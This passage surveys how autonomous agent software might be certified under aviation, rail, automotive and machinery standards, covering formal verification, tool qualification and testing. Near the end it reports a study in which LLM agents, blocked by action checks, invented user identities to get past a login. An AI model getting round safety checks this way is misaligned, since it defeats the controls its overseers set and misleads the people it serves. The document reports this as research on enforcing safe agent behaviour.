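Under DO-178C, developers normally test the code against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Under DO-333, a formal analysis can replace some of this testing if the notation has a precise mathematical meaning, the method is sound, and the developer states and justifies every assumption. A sound method never reports a property as true when it may be false. If the analysis also replaces the coverage measurements, the developer must show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended.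 Some tests on the target computer are always necessary.

A Gwendolen agent checked with AJPF could meet the first condition through Gwendolen's operational semantics. The second condition would take more work, because AJPF's result also depends on the interpreter and on any data the developer told JPF to ignore. An applicant with a GOAL agent would have to either supply the missing proof about AIL's interpreter or fly with the interpreter that AJPF checked.

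Developers also have to justify trusting their tools. A tool needs qualification, meaning documented evidence that it works as intended, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. DO-178C sets how strict the qualification must be, and DO-330 describes how to carry it out. The strictest of the five tool levels, TQL-1, applies to a tool such as a code generator that could put an error into Level A software. A model checker can only miss an existing error, so it needs a less strict level. That level is TQL-4 if the software is Level A or B and the developer also uses the tool's result to skip other work, and TQL-5 otherwise.

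For AJPF, the evidence would have to cover JPF, the construction of the property's automaton and the search for accepting loops. Isabelle has an advantage because its kernel is small, although its users still have to justify their definitions.

The interpreter is a harder problem because it runs on board, so it counts as airborne software and must itself meet DO-178C. AIL interpreters are written in Java, so DO-332, RTCA's supplement for object-oriented languages, would also apply. Verifying 44 plans is of limited use to an applicant who cannot also provide evidence for the interpreter that executes them.

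### Trains, cars and machines

Standards in other industries are less specific about the role of formal methods. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, which depend on how likely a malfunction is and how much harm it could do. According to Fisher and colleagues, the standard recommends formal methods at every level except the lowest. DO-333 goes further and specifies which verification objectives a proof can satisfy and what the developer must show for the proof to count.

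Because formal verification is expensive, railways apply it mainly to their most critical functions, such as signalling and braking. Authorities can approve a driverless rail system without verifying an agent. By 2020, driverless underground trains had run in Nuremberg for over a decade without an accident. These trains make few decisions because they follow fixed tracks where obstacles are rare.

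ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, adapts IEC 61508 to cars and covers hardware and software faults. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that a car can cause when everything works as designed, for example when its camera misreads an unusual scene. The approval process also differs. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. For most machinery in the EU, the manufacturer assesses the product and declares that it conforms.

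### Rules for autonomous functions in late 2026

Fisher and colleagues surveyed the standards in 2020 and found that most hardly mentioned autonomy. Certification commonly assumed that developers could list every hazard in advance and that the list would not change during the system's life. Neither assumption suits a robot that works among the public or learns after delivery.

Fisher and colleagues named the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic as an obstacle because it required a person who could control the vehicle. An amendment in force since July 2022 now lets an automated driving system count as the driver if it meets national technical and traffic rules. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the Act's full scheme into force in the second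 half of 2027.

From January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour develops through machine learning. The behaviour of a BDI program with fixed plans does not develop in this way, so the program may not need this assessment. A learned vision system that supplies the program's beliefs might still need it if the vision system performs a safety function.

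DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to DO-178C, is still the current edition in aviation. It does not rule out proofs about agents, but neither document has objectives for beliefs, goals or plans, so the applicant and the certification authority would have to agree on what such a proof shows.

Britain's nuclear regulator has taken a first step towards such an agreement. Its staff helped write principles for autonomous robots in hazardous environments, which *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* cites in favour of BDI agents. One principle is that autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible. This principle supports using a readable decision-maker, but it does not set the level of evidence needed for approval.

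### Examining software as one examines a pilot

The strongest argument for agent verification builds on the idea behind the aircraft studies, that software replacing a licensed pilot should meet the same requirements as the pilot. If the agent making the decisions is a separate program with readable rules, an authority can check it against those requirements without inferring the reasons for its decisions from the aircraft's movements.

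The framework of Fisher and colleagues divides an autonomous system into three layers:

- **Reactions** control the machine from moment to moment, as an autopilot does.
- **Rules** govern normal situations, as the Rules of the Air do.
- **Principles** guide the system in situations the rules did not foresee, including when to break a rule.

Agent verification suits the second and third layers. Not every machine needs all three layers. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can switch itself off when it gets stuck, so it has little need for principles.

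The framework derives its requirements by starting with what a human must show to get a licence. Simulators can test physical skills such as landing. A written exam would be a poor test of whether software knows the rules, because the software could store the answers without being able to apply them. An examiner should instead run scenarios or formally verify the behaviour. Priorities can also be tested. Suppose a drone is about to crash and can reach an empty area only by crossing a forbidden boundary. It should tell air traffic control and cross, because obeying the boundary would mean crashing where people live. If the priorities are explicit in the program, a verifier can check that it always ranks them this way.

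A proof has two advantages over a human pilot's licence test. An examiner can test a pilot in only a few situations and has to trust that the pilot will cope with similar ones, while a model checker tries every situation in its environment model. The proof also applies to every identical copy of the program, whereas each pilot needs a separate test.

A licence test is short because examiners can assume a lot about human candidates. No rule tells a pilot to keep checking that both wings are attached, since any pilot would notice if one came off. Fisher and colleagues describe a real flight on which an exploding engine set off many apparently unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. An agent with a plan for each alert could satisfy every rule about those alerts without recognising their common cause. The framework therefore supplements the licence requirements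 with whatever people assume about humans, the laws and their justified exceptions, and any assumptions about a human operator that are built into the controls.

Someone also has to state how much useful work the system must do. An automated air traffic controller could keep all aircraft apart by grounding them, and a courier could satisfy the rule against dropping parcels by never leaving the depot. Fisher and colleagues want regulators to specify requirements such as the minimum traffic and the longest acceptable wait.

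The licensing argument therefore works best for duties that people have already written down precisely. Even then, translating the text into formulas is a large task. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues considered it hopeless to expect existing software to turn whole standards into clean and complete formulas. Experts also make mistakes when they translate single rules by hand, as the faulty formulas in several of the published agent studies show.

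### The evidence an approval needs

The table sets the main kinds of evidence against what a successful check of an agent provides.

| Evidence needed | From agent verification | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions follow the stated rules | Supplied, for every run in the environment model | Evidence that the deployed program and interpreter match the checked ones |
| Decisions have acceptable reasons | Supplied, where properties refer to beliefs and goals | Agreement on what each belief means |
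| Requirements are correct and complete | Partly: formalising rules can expose conflicts and ambiguities | A search for missing rules |
| Developers know the hazards | Partly: counterexamples can reveal dangerous sequences | Hazard analysis of the whole system |
| Changes do not make the system unsafe | Partly: developers can repeat the check | A review of everything else the change affects |
| Sensors and perception are accurate | Left out: the check takes percepts as given | Measured error rates in the intended surroundings |
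| The system responds in time | Left out: AJPF cannot check deadlines | Timing analysis and tests |
| The machine moves as commanded | Left out | Proofs about the controllers and physical tests |
| The computer and other hardware work | Left out | Tests on the target computer and failure rates |
| The verification tools work | Left out: each tool adds to what needs evidence | Tool qualification |
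| Operators can supervise the system | Left out | Training, procedures and trials with users |

The missing items can account for most of the risk. If the courier's location sensor places it at the wrong door in one delivery out of 1,000, a perfect decision-maker will still leave about one parcel in 1,000 with the wrong person. The proof divides the work, so the developer no longer has to test every decision together with every sensor error and can concentrate on whether the courier's beliefs are accurate enough.

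An incomplete requirement is harder to deal with, because the other evidence may not reveal it either. In the 2014 aircraft study, for example, the developers interviewed experts about airmanship, but a hazard that no expert mentioned would have been missing from the properties and probably from the simulator too. This is a reason to keep some tests whose designers have not seen the formal properties.

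None of the studies described here reports a certified product that relied on verifying a cognitive agent program. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that systems like those in their examples were unlikely to be certified at the time, though this might change. A company might have used agent verification without publishing it, but these studies give applicants no public precedent to follow.

### Whether tests could do the same job

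An applicant could try to avoid the work of a proof by testing the agent thoroughly. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many different runs such tests would have to cover. They describe a BDI program as a tree in which each goal has several plans and each plan has subgoals. If a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal.

One example has three levels of goals, with two plans per goal. Each plan at the lowest level is a single action. Each higher-level plan consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, another subgoal and a final action. The program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions in total, and 128 possible runs if nothing can fail.

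To include failures, suppose each of a goal's two plans has s successful and f failed runs. The agent can succeed with the first plan it tries, or fail with one and succeed with the other. It can begin with either plan, so the goal has 2s + 2fs successful runs. For the goal to fail, both plans must fail, which can happen in 2f² ways. If each subgoal has S successful and F failed runs, the plan above it has S² successful runs, because both subgoals must succeed. It has 1 + F + S + SF + S² failed runs, one term for each of the five steps that might fail. Starting with one successful and one failed run for each single-action plan gives:

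| Level | Successful runs per plan | Failed runs per plan | Successful runs per goal | Failed runs per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 16 | 31 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Top | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 | about 6.3 trillion | about 18.2 trillion |

Testing all these runs at 1,000 per second would take nearly 780 years. The count is an upper bound, because it assumes that either plan is always applicable and that any action can fail. In a real program, the plans' conditions would rule out many combinations. If at most one action fails in each run, the same formulas give only 11,776 runs.

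Model checking can be feasible even when a program has a large number of runs. The courier with an unreliable gripper has infinitely many runs but only four states, and a model checker explores each state only once. The result therefore favours model checking when many runs share states, but not when each run leaves different data behind.

Few testers try to cover every run, however. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017), Winikoff considered a weaker criterion, which requires that tests follow every edge of the program's control-flow graph at least once. This takes far fewer tests. In the example above, eight tests without failures can run every plan to completion, 62 more can make each action fail once, and another 21 can make each goal fail. These 91 tests would cover all these events, provided the tester can choose the plans and cause the failures.

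Even for Level A software, DO-178C requires tests to exercise the code's decisions and the conditions within them, but not every possible run. Testing an agent to this standard may therefore be practical. The developer has to measure coverage on the agent's plans, though, because the plans are data for the interpreter. A test suite could exercise every line of the interpreter's Java code and still leave most plans untried.

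Tests that cover every edge can also miss faults that depend on a combination of steps. Testing each of the vacuum cleaner's plans alone would cover everything in those plans, but would not expose the interleavings that leave a room dirty. A developer might therefore use coverage tests to find broken plans and reserve model checking for the few rules that must hold in every combination.

Simulation adds the physical surroundings that both approaches tend to leave out. Developers often have to rewrite a BDI program for the simulator or connect two separate systems, and the simulated agent may then behave differently from the deployed one. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) connects the agent framework JaKtA to the simulator Alchemist so that the same agent code can run in simulation and in deployment. In a discrete-event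 simulation, time jumps from one event to the next, and developers can reproduce a run exactly.

The developer still has to decide how much of the reasoning cycle counts as one event. If a whole cycle is one event, nothing else can happen between when a courier checks the depot door and when it moves, as with an atomic section in AJPF. Baiardi and colleagues showed with a simulated group of drones that an unsuitable choice can give misleading results.

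Developers can use simulation to test the assumptions behind a proof, such as how long messages take or how far a robot rolls before it stops. They can also replay a counterexample in simulation to see whether it leads to physical harm.

### When a language model makes the decisions

Many newer agents choose their actions using a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text. Such an agent may have no belief base or goal base for a checker to read, so B(courier, at_customer) may not refer to anything in the program. The LLM might output "I am at the customer's", but that sentence may not have caused the agent to drop the parcel.

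A short set of rules also can't describe what the agent can do next. The same prompt can produce different replies, and the provider may replace the model. A checker could in principle branch on every possible reply, but a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments allows 10¹⁵ replies of just three fragments. Developers therefore usually verify something around the model instead, such as its plan, its permitted actions or the workflow that calls it.

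*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in LLM agents, and finds that translation into a formal language is the bottleneck. On a benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote problems with correct syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but the gap between correct syntax and intended meaning shows why a tool's acceptance of a formula is poor evidence that the formula is right.

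In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had LLMs translate each plan from ordinary language into a transition system and a property of the form ◇goal. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached its goal. For comparison, the same LLMs judged directly whether each plan was valid.

| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy when there was a verdict | F1 score |
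|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48 |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95 |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30 |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65 |

The F1 score combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that the method accepted. Both models did better without the model checker. If a missing verdict counts as an error, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV falls to about 89%. The formal method also took about three times as long.

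The LLM wrote both the model and the property, so these figures are not evidence against model checking itself. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. The method may also accept an invalid plan even when the translation follows their instructions. Suppose the courier's plan is "drop, pick, move, drop". The first step is impossible because the courier has no parcel. In the translation they describe, an action has no effect if its precondition is false, so unless the model also stops there, it continues with the other three steps and satisfies ◇delivered.

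Unlike a direct verdict, the formal version produces a model and a property that a person can inspect. This could matter more for certification than a few points of accuracy, but only if someone compares the model with the plan.

Other developers check each action before the LLM agent performs it. In one study of customer-service tasks covered by Dantas and colleagues, such checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a check blocked them, the agents tried other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identities to get past a login. A system that steers the LLM towards a permitted action while it is still generating its reply had better results. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

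Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. Their search also missed at least ten studies that appear to qualify. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how another agent would perform.

Methods for BDI programs apply more directly if developers put the LLM inside an explicit workflow. In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a language in which the developer writes the steps, branches, loops and stored variables, and the LLM carries out individual steps. They suggest adding conditions that must hold before and after each step and proving them in a proof assistant, but their experiments measure task performance rather than verification.

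For example, a workflow might ask an LLM whether a photograph shows a damaged parcel and continue with the delivery only if the answer is no. A checker can try both answers, just as AJPF tries arbitrary percepts, and prove that a "yes" always sends the parcel to a human inspector. The guarantee holds whichever LLM the developer uses, as long as the workflow accepts only those two answers and the LLM has no other way to act. Measuring how often the LLM overlooks real damage still requires tests on photographs.
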